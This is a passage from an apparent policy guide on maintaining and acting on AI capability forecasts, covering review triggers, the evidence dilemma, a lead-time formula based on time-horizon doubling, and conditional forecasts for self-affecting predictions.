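Entries about AI go out of date quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed frontier models as performing well below expert level on FrontierMath. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest tier. The Government Office for Science developed the UK's first AI scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025.

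A yearly review is therefore too slow on its own. Any of these events should also prompt one:

- a new measurement falls outside the forecaster's range
- researchers change the measure or its tasks
- someone finds an error in the data or the model
- the speaker revises the claim
- a critic proposes an alternative trend that passes the tests for disputed trends

The old entry should stay on file beside the new one, with the reason for the change. ICD 203 requires analysts to make clear whether new information or different reasoning led to a new judgement. This distinction matters for AI claims because correcting a model can move a forecast by years, as happened with AI 2027.

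Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI models have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means when a model crosses one. But if nothing is automatic, an official can always find a reason to wait. One compromise is to require a review within, say, 30 days of a model crossing the threshold, and leave the response open.

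Waiting for strong evidence may leave governments no time to prepare, but acting early on limited evidence may lead them to adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma".

How early to start depends on how long the preparation takes. If a ministry needs L months to prepare for models with a time horizon of H hours, and the horizon doubles every D months, it has to start when the horizon reaches

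H × 2^(−L/D).

Suppose a ministry needs two years to prepare for models that can do 160-hour software tasks, about a month's work. If it waited until those models existed, it would be two years late. If models' time horizon (the length of the tasks they can do) doubles every six months, the ministry has to start when the horizon is 10 hours. If it doubles every four months, the ministry has to start at 2.5 hours. By METR's main estimates, frontier models have already passed both levels.

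The dilemma is less severe for preparations that are useful on any timeline, which Sarma and colleagues say include technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They want security policy to respond to capabilities models have demonstrated, even before release, whereas labour policy can respond to measured effects on jobs and wages. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to lay the groundwork before many people lose their jobs.

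### Forecasts that change what they predict

Acting on a forecast can also change whether it comes true. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, which may speed up progress, while pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. The Semiconductor Industry Association reinforced Moore's law by using it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments plan for the same pace.

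Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital's computers within two years. The government pays for better defences, and no attack succeeds. Her forecast now looks too high. She may have been right about what would have happened without the new defences, but she can't claim that she was, because nobody can observe it.

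She could avoid some of this trouble by making two conditional forecasts: 60% if hospitals keep their present defences, and 20% if the government pays for better ones. People can score only the forecast whose condition is met, but the minister can see from the pair how much the forecaster thinks better defences would help. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for this reason. If she gives only one number, she should say whether it allows for the government's response, and the classifier should copy that into the claim record.

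A laboratory's forecast of rapid progress needs the same care, because it may help raise the money that makes the progress possible. If the forecast comes true, the laboratory deserves credit for accuracy, but the result doesn't show that progress would have been as fast without that money.
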